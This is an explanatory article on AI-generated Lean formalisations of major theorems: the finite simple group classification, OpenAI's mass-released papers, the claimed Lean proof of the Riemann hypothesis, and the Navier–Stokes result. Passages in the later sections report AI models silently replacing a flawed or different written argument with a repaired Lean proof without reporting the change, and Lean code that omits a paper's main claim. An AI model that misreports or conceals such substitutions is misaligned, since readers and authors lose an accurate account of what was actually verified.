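A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which is the Monster.

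The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In November 2024, on the Zulip Chat Archive, Buzzard bet that an AI system would formalise it in Lean before people did. A team at Tsinghua University worked on part of the formalisation for seven months of 2026. Its AI system wrote 994,000 lines and proved four of the theorems leading to the classification, starting with the odd order theorem. In September, the Han Yangmei article still described the full classification as very far off.

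Axiom released the full Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on 26 October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

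The work exposed errors in the published proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom lists 34 more serious departures from the literature. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, traces the problem to a 1986 argument by Walter that relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from two-by-two matrices. Axiom's system proved a new theorem to fill the gap, with help from group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The error had stood for 40 years in one of the most important proofs in algebra, which is a strong argument for formalising old mathematics as well as new.

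### How far the proof supports the statement

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups can't be stated without definitions that Mathlib lacks, including most of the sporadic groups. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 of the library's files. Only the definitions, about 5,600 lines, affect what the theorem means. They would fill about 110 pages at 50 lines a page.

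A counting argument supports Buzzard's remark that the proof is the best evidence for these definitions, though the remark sounds circular because we are supposed to learn what the proof proves from the statement.

Suppose that the infinite families in the Lean list are correct and that each of its 26 sporadic entries describes exactly one group. Mathematicians know of 26 sporadic groups, none of which belongs to a family. If the theorem is true, every finite simple group is on the list, so each of the 26 entries must describe a different sporadic group. If somebody had mistyped one number in the definition of the Monster, the real Monster would almost certainly be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

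The argument uses the published proofs that the 26 groups exist, but not the published proof that there are no others. It would not detect two definitions with swapped names, which would confuse a reader but leave the theorem intact. Making a family slightly too large would also do no harm. For instance, PSL₂(2) and PSL₂(3) belong to a natural family but aren't simple, and listing them by mistake would not affect the theorem because it is only about simple groups.

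The weak point in Buzzard's remark is the assumption that each entry describes exactly one group. Mathematicians studying simple groups often started from a description such as "a simple group in which the elements that commute with a certain element of order two form such-and-such a group", then had to prove that only one group fits, which could be very hard. If a Lean definition merely repeated the description, the formal theorem would leave out that part of the classification and be easier to prove. So the remark holds up only if someone confirms that every entry constructs a particular group, which is much less work than checking every number in 5,600 lines.

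Definitions of the right form are available. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it, and defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations. A presentation determines a single group by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. Buzzard wrote on the Zulip Chat Archive in 2024 that such definitions should be easy to write but that proving anything about them would be much harder.

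*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) has since done much of that harder work separately. It constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight of the infinite families, and proves how many elements the groups have and that they are simple. A Lean proof that Axiom's version of one of these groups is isomorphic to Höhn's would test the definition without relying on the classification. Höhn's list does not yet include the Monster or 10 other sporadic groups.

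When a theorem needs no special definitions, its statement is easy to test independently. The Lean version of the odd order theorem states, entirely in Mathlib's vocabulary, that every finite group of odd size is solvable. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package index, records a proof from July. Comparator accepted this proof against a statement of the theorem that the maintainers of a benchmark had already written themselves.

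### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's release of 6 October consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems rather than one enormous proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By their count, about 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Buzzard's figure of around 45% includes papers with any Lean code.

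OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard notes that the cause was a sign error and that none of the three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to show that formalization works. If 45% of papers have Lean code, three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six, and if the same mistake ran through all three, they count as only one case. The better reason to trust the formalized papers is that the kernel would reject a proof with a sign error. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

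The Lean code supports a paper only if it proves what the paper claims. In about 38 (13%) of the 290 cases that Buzzard counts, the code omits the main theorem.

Buzzard's example is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The conjecture says that a certain well-behaved kind of extension of the ring (a "flat" one) never has a smaller multiplicity than the ring itself. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this with no restrictions. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in its own right. The Lean file is in a folder of challenges for comparator, so a user could run comparator, get a correct pass, and still have no confirmation of the paper's main claim.

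OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises formalizations of "many of the proofs" and says that more will follow. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were unfinished. The 45% figure is not the share of papers that have been verified, and OpenAI did not claim it was, but the phrase "comes with Lean code" is easy to misread that way.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of even the other theorems matched the written ones. A month later, many of Buzzard's tests still had to be done, although he expected the code to pass.

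Some of the papers are easy to check in this respect. One 199-page paper proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros of this function govern how regularly the primes are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

Other papers depend on results elsewhere in the release. One 62-page paper concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in rational numbers. It relies on two other new results from the same collection, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Lean code for such a paper must either prove the borrowed results or assume them as hypotheses, as Logical Intelligence did with the Erdős counterexample. Readers can tell which only by reading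 the formal statement.

### When the statement takes thousands of lines

The length of a proof has little to do with how hard its statement is to audit. In July 2026 Buzzard received a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity, and Grothendieck had asked whether this also holds for group schemes, a geometric generalisation of groups. One AI model had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails, and another had formalised the argument. After a quick scan for malicious code, Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it said what it should, and that the proof compiled.

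| Theorem | Lines of Lean in the proof | Definitions to read outside Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Grothendieck's question | 1,076 | None |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 13 million | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | More than 10,000 lines |

The Hodge conjecture is the hardest case. Roughly, it is the claim that certain features in the topology of a space defined by polynomial equations all come from smaller spaces of the same kind inside it. Stating it requires the "cycle class map", which takes each smaller space to the feature it produces. Mathlib lacks this map and several other things the statement needs, so the Lean version proposed for DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection includes its own definitions.

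Buzzard's argument about the finite simple groups does not help here, because there is no proof to support the definitions, and even a proof would leave open whether the statement is too weak. The known special cases offer a partial test. Mathematicians proved the conjecture for subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space about a century ago, and a formal proof of that case from the same definitions would show that they behave properly there. For the other cases, experts in algebraic geometry who also read Lean would have to check the definitions, and few people have both skills.

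Larger libraries may eventually reduce the number of definitions people must read to check a formal statement. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a library of about 16 million lines covering the whole Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry. Every Lean declaration links to the passage it formalises, so a reader can check a single definition against its source, and mathematicians who use a definition may notice mistakes in it. But nobody can have compared the whole library with its source yet, so statements that rely on it still depend on definitions that people may not have read.

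The established way to settle such definitions is to get them through Mathlib's review. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026, according to Claude's assessment of the Fermat proof.

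## The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof, together with an archive of Lean code. The archive has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of it. Alpöge released no paper, and Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that he chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

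### The statement in Mathlib

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 the sum is π²/6, about 1.645. At s = 1 the terms shrink too slowly and the total grows without limit. Euler noticed that the same sum equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this is why properties of ζ carry information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all these other points have real part 1/2.

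Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in two lines. The first, `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=`, names a proposition without asserting that it is true. The second begins with `∀ (s : ℂ)`, meaning "for every complex number s". Three hypotheses about s follow in brackets, each with an underscore in place of a name because nothing later refers to it. The first hypothesis, `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)`, is that the zeta function is 0 at s.

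The second hypothesis, `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))`, excludes the trivial zeros by requiring that no natural number n satisfies s = −2(n + 1). Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the "+ 1" is needed to make the excluded values start at −2 instead of 0. The same convention made Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem false.

The third hypothesis, `(_ : s ≠ 1)`, excludes the point where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined. Mathlib assigns a value there anyway, as it does for division by zero. If that value were 0, s = 1 would be a counterexample without this hypothesis, since its real part is not 1/2. The value is (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The hypothesis is therefore redundant, but it means readers don't need to know the value.

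The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is one half. Real parts are real numbers, so `1 / 2` has its usual value.

The remaining term to check is `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines very differently from the sum above. Readers can confirm that it is the right function without working through the definition. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except possibly at 1. Away from 1, only one function has both properties. Mathlib also has a proof that the value at 2 is π²/6.

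Other people had written and reviewed the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before a proof existed. Readers therefore didn't have to check thousands of lines of new definitions, as they did for the finite simple groups, or wonder whether Claude had chosen an interpretation that was easier to prove.

This applies fully to only one of the five theorems in the release. The other four concern the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are versions of the zeta function whose terms carry a repeating pattern of weights. These functions help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Alpöge's archive puts the statements of these four theorems in a separate short file. The theorems state that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Mathematicians also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families,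 including Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions, which the theorems do not cover.

Someone who still distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can turn to Robin's inequality, a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis that does not involve that function. It says that the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n for every whole number n above 5,040, which is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization of this equivalence, and according to Maier, the resulting proof of the inequality passed a full comparator run.

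### The first day of checks

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the archive the day it appeared and posted results as they came in. The table gives the main results as of 22:05 UTC that evening, taken from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | No errors |
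| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | About 18:17 | All accepted |
| nanoda on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | 21:19 | All five theorems match |
| lean4lean, file by file | About 21:55 | All accepted, five of them after a rerun |

The five files that needed a rerun contain long calculations that exceeded lean4lean's default step limit. They passed once Sutherland raised it.

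The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. The build used Lean 4.33.1, the August release that fixed the three bugs Selsam had reported.

The challenge file used to compare statements imports only Mathlib. Con-leche, Breitner's verified checker, confirmed that the archive proves exactly the five theorems stated in that file.

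Some checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The con-leche and con-ron versions shipped with Lean 4.36 declined it because it uses one inductive type of a kind they did not support, and Sutherland had to build a newer con-leche from source. The lean4lean from the same release could not read the older library. Lean's default kernel, its paranoid version and comparator were still working through the export. In one run, comparator had already matched the statements and axioms but had not finished the kernel checks.

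Most of these gaps closed over the next two days. Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November con-ron had accepted the proof too. Volunteers had also rebuilt the archive in a sandbox without network access and obtained the same export. Kevin Buzzard was still waiting for comparator.

It is less clear when Lean's official kernel finished checking the export. A statement of 21 November lists it among the checkers that had finished, but a day later Maier counted its run as unfinished. The discrepancy matters little for the result, because the same kernel had already accepted every file in the replay and several separately written kernels had accepted the export.

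In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo recorded a separate verification run that started from Alpöge's archive. By 21 November, all the files had compiled, the only axioms used were the standard three, and the replay had accepted every file. Nanoda had checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend and found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems encountered.

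Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had also written the proof and most of con-leche, which raises fair doubts about how independent the checks were. But people had written the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean before this proof existed, and the results of those programs don't depend on who runs them. Others could also repeat the runs without Claude, and with Sutherland's files they wouldn't need to build anything. The export is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche checks it with around 50 gigabytes of memory.

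### The certification

On 21 November, about a day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement on the Lean community blog. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and its proof were correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement.

Their four grounds answer the four questions Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The statement is in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the archive and got the same export file. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, had matched Alpöge's theorem against a file importing only Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, had accepted the export.

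The communities did not wait for every run to finish. Buzzard's caution was reasonable for a result this famous, but the remaining work was the slowest part of a job that other programs had already done. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

The certification names only the Riemann hypothesis. The checks covered it and the four generalized theorems together, so the evidence for those four is nearly the same, except that their wording had not been through Mathlib's review.

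On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claims to prove the generalized hypothesis, but with an ordinary written argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Such reports are weak evidence that the proof is wrong, because AI models often raise serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix, as *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, points out. Three days later, it was still unclear whether Masullo's proof was correct, while the far longer Lean proof had passed its checks in one day.

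### Accepted before anyone understood it

The Lean code did not supply an argument that people could follow. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer true. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof, which everyone can now try to read. In his view, Alpöge is not claiming credit in the traditional sense. The post ends, "Now the work on RH can begin." The following week supports Persiflage's view, because other people began to explain and shorten the proof within days, which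 they could not have done if it were unpublished. Conrad's objection has more force against an author who leaves the explaining to others, and Alpöge has said that he intends to write the argument up properly.

Mathematicians have also begun to use the result. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) uses the Lindelöf hypothesis, a limit on how fast the zeta function can grow that follows from the Riemann hypothesis, to bound how many zeros certain related functions can have with real part above 3/4. The paper cites the proof as "verified by Lean according to the announcement". Its argument needs only the truth of the hypothesis, so it doesn't require an understanding of why the hypothesis is true.

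### How the argument runs

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for curves over finite fields, where mathematicians proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. To bound the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes at each point to a high order, or "multiplicity". The polynomial's degree limits its total number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, and so limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts.

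Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), separates the argument into an estimate about primes and two deductions from it. The estimate concerns sums such as the sum of (y/n − 1) log p over all prime powers n = pᵏ ≤ y, which should be close to y log y − (1 + γ)y. For y = 10 million, that is about 145 million, and the error is at most about 150 if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would make the error swing much more widely as y grows.

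Alpöge's proof uses the theta lifts to show that certain combinations of such errors stay below roughly the square root of x for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. An upper limit is enough because a zero causes swings in both directions. Complex analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2 would break the limit. A zero to the left would have a mirror image on the right, by a symmetry of the zeta function, so there are none on the left either.

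Two kernels have separately checked that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, with the estimate as an explicit hypothesis. The two deductions use methods that analytic number theorists know well. The hard part is proving the estimate, which involves theta lifts, Galois representations and much else.

Rubinstein's written guide divides the work in nearly the same place. Its first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function, in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

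On paper, the draft shows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true if thirteen other statements are. A reader can follow the overall argument but has to rely on Lean for the hardest part. This is still progress, because a specialist can now work on one of those statements without first reading 17 million lines. The draft also works through the simplest case in full, which uses the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve.

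### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The archive was hard to learn from because it had almost no comments, and the rh-trim project tried to map it and cut it down. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest was for building the tools that argument needed, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the five theorems did not use would have shortened the code by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

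On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude published a complete rewrite as *grh-lean*. It proves the same five theorems, with their statements unchanged word for word, and comes in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original, and the readable one has about 300,000, with documentation and a guide to the code. According to Jay, an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the new version in one to two hours if Mathlib is already compiled, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Alpöge had expected the argument to become much shorter, and shortening it took five days.

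The rewrite also made the proof small enough for comparator to finish checking. On 26 November Rubinstein ran comparator on the compact edition, and all six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. Waterloo's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs on two machines also accepted the proof. Since the new proof establishes the same five theorems without relying on the old archive, these results remove any doubt about the theorems that the unfinished runs of 20 November might have left.

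By Jay's rough conversion, 76,000 lines would come to fewer than 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of code to prose. A determined group of specialists could read that many, though compact code leaves out most of what a reader wants to know, such as why anyone would try a given step.

On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) built on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation of the hypothesis from a single kind of average, taken over a weighted sum of inert primes. Inert primes are primes that stay prime in a larger number system. For example, 3 is inert among the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers, but 5 is not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). The derivation needs only an upper bound on the average at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, because these samples are enough to detect any zero to the right of the critical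 line.

This makes the analytic half of the proof short enough for a number theorist to read in one sitting. Holtz also restates the remaining arithmetic estimate more simply, on a single space, but does not derive the bound it requires, so readers still have to go to the Lean code for that derivation.

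## When the written proof and the checked proof differ

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper. More often, an AI system produces both a written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem, and its developers publish them together. Lean's kernel has checked only the Lean proof, though readers may assume it has checked the paper too. The Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but the paper's argument may be different and may be wrong.

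*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives examples ranging from a school-level inequality to OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem. It separates two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, someone has already written a faithful formal statement, and an AI system uses the written proof as a guide to find a Lean proof. The system succeeds if Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the system must translate a whole text and preserve every definition, lemma and step of reasoning. Only the second task would show whether the written proof is correct, and Lean cannot check whether a system has done it.

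### A wrong proof that comes out right

Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof starts from a false factorization, p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and concludes that p(x) can't be negative because neither factor is. The factorization fails at x = 0, where the product is −1 but p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the inequality because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1.

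When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model found the correct factorization and returned a proof that compiles. The theorem was true even though the written proof was flawed, so the kernel accepted the corrected Lean version. Someone who saw only the written proof and heard that the Lean version compiles would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

In another test, the written proof was correct but the model replaced it anyway. The theorem was that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is at least 0. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model skipped that step because the sum already equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

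These substitutions are unsurprising. A system that revises its attempt until Lean accepts it need not stay close to the original argument, and has to abandon any argument that is wrong.

This weakens a common argument for formalization. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, urges authors to formalize their own papers, partly because writing the computer-checked proof will catch any mistake in the written one. That holds for an author who writes the formal proof by hand and gets stuck at the faulty step. It can also hold for an AI system that reports what it finds. Buzzard gave a formalization tool some notes on group schemes that AI models had written for him, and the tool reported a false claim that he had missed and gave a counterexample. But if the system repairs the mistake and returns only the repaired proof, the author doesn't learn of it.

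### Two estimates in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time, even though its energy stays bounded. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the argument in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

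Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the written proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and described two places where they differ. The first is in a lemma about functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges join up. The lemma bounds the solution φ of the equation Nφ = F, where N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂ is the derivative in a slanted direction. In the paper, m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ, while the corresponding Lean theorems require m + 5.

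The reason is that the two proofs use different numbers of derivatives to show that a sum is finite. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair k = (k₁, k₂) of integers. Solving the equation means dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, up to a constant. Since √2 is irrational, this number is 0 only when k₁ and k₂ are both 0, but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03. The paper relies on a bound showing that the division enlarges each wave by at most a factor of about |k|, which one derivative offsets. The other three derivatives shrink the waves by a factor of |k|³. That makes their sum finite, since on a two-dimensional grid any power above |k|² is enough. For this step, the Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that requires four derivatives instead of three.

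By this count, the paper's estimate is also correct and the Lean version is just weaker, but the kernel never checked the paper's estimate.

The second difference is larger. OpenAI's construction produces one solution that blows up. To conclude that no other solution stays smooth, the proof must show that two solutions of the same problem agree. One step bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge of a ball of radius R. The paper's bound depends on R and on B, which measures how far apart the two solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on A, which measures how steeply their difference varies. Another estimate in the paper limits B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so it can't be used to derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound.

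The two proofs also reach their bounds by different routes. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem and reaches it through the derivatives of the difference, which introduces A. The routes probably differ because a paper can simply cite a theorem, while in Lean somebody has to prove any theorem the library lacks. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

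Bastounis and colleagues state that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct. They claim only that the paper and the code do not match, not that the paper contains an error. In the exchanges they publish, they told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected an unfaithful translation before asking it to look for one. Such a leading question can produce spurious findings, but they also checked these two by hand, and the "+ 5" is visible in the Lean hypotheses. They expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, though they have examined that proof only briefly.

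### What the Lean code settles

The main answer to this criticism is that the theorem holds regardless of what the paper contains. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that in theory, once a statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant and "only its existence matters". He allows two exceptions: people who change a program have to repair the proofs about it, and a very complicated proof can use up a checker's memory. Neither affects whether the theorem is true. Buzzard's four questions on Xena also do not include whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument.

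The description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the code, fits this answer. According to the description, the repository contains formalizations of the "results presented" in the two papers, which most naturally means their theorems. But a lemma is also a result, so a reader could reasonably expect the code to include the estimate with m + 4 derivatives.

Press reports have both overstated and understated what the Lean code establishes. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described it as a formalization of the argument, which is only partly true. On a Greek technology site, Amprazis (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that the mismatches cast doubt on the validity of OpenAI's proof, which Bastounis and colleagues had expressly said they were not claiming. Quanta Magazine correctly reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in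 the result.

The checked theorem is also less detailed than the paper's main claim. According to the repository, it states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The paper's abstract adds that the fluid starts from rest and that its velocity grows without limit. The Lean code may well establish both along the way, but anyone relying on them would need to check the code. A mathematician who wants to use the sharper torus estimate elsewhere has only the written proof to rely on.

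A practical remedy is to settle the formal statement of every lemma before anyone looks for a proof. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud et al., 2026) presents a system that drafts a Lean statement for each item in a document. An AI reviewer compares each draft with the source and sends back any that are unfaithful, and the prover starts only when the statements are locked. Under these rules GPT-6 Astra would have had to prove the torus estimate with m + 4 derivatives or report that it could not. The AI reviewer can make mistakes, and the reasoning between the lemmas would remain unchecked. But every numbered claim in the paper would have a Lean proof, and readers would have much shorter gaps to fill.

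Matching every lemma would not have addressed a more basic complaint about the Navier–Stokes result. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem, written in 2000, also allows a version with a force, which is the one OpenAI solved. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force. "The Clay Problem is settled," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, but the main problem is not. As with some Erdős problems, the loophole was in the written problem, so a faithful formal statement kept it.

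### Translation and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarise informally as saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". They measure difficulty against the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

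A program can still approach the answer to the halting problem. It runs the given program for s steps and answers "no" unless that program has stopped by then. As s grows, the answer settles on the correct one, although nobody can be sure when it has settled. The Solvability Complexity Index of a problem is the number of such limits needed to solve it. Problems that an ordinary computation can solve need none, the halting problem needs one, and harder problems need more. For yes-or-no questions about natural numbers, the index corresponds to the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, an older classification based on how often a question switches between "there is" and "for every".

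Their example is an imaginary textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity holds for every number, but r exists only if such an n exists. If the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution.

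A Lean translation can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, n is then 0 and r is 1, and the translation proves the identity for a number that the textbook never defined.

To find out whether the equation for some n has no solution, a program can try every n up to s and every candidate solution up to t. If t grows while s stays fixed, the program eventually gives the correct answer for the values of n up to s and stops changing it. Letting s grow afterwards gives the full answer, so two limits are enough. Bastounis and colleagues prove that one limit is not enough if the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n.

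The proof uses a theorem from the study of Hilbert's tenth problem. For any program, the theorem gives a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. "Some n has no solution" can then mean "this program runs for ever on some input". Even a person who could look up the answer to every halting question could not always decide whether such a statement is true. Similar definitions with more switches between "there is" and "for every" need three limits, four, or any higher number, so no finite number of limits is enough for a translator that must recognise all of them.

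The theorem has little bearing on ordinary statements. It rules out a translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses, but a translator may also return "unknown." Similarly, no program can decide for every recursive function whether it stops, so Rocq's kernel rejects any function it cannot confirm will stop, including some that would.

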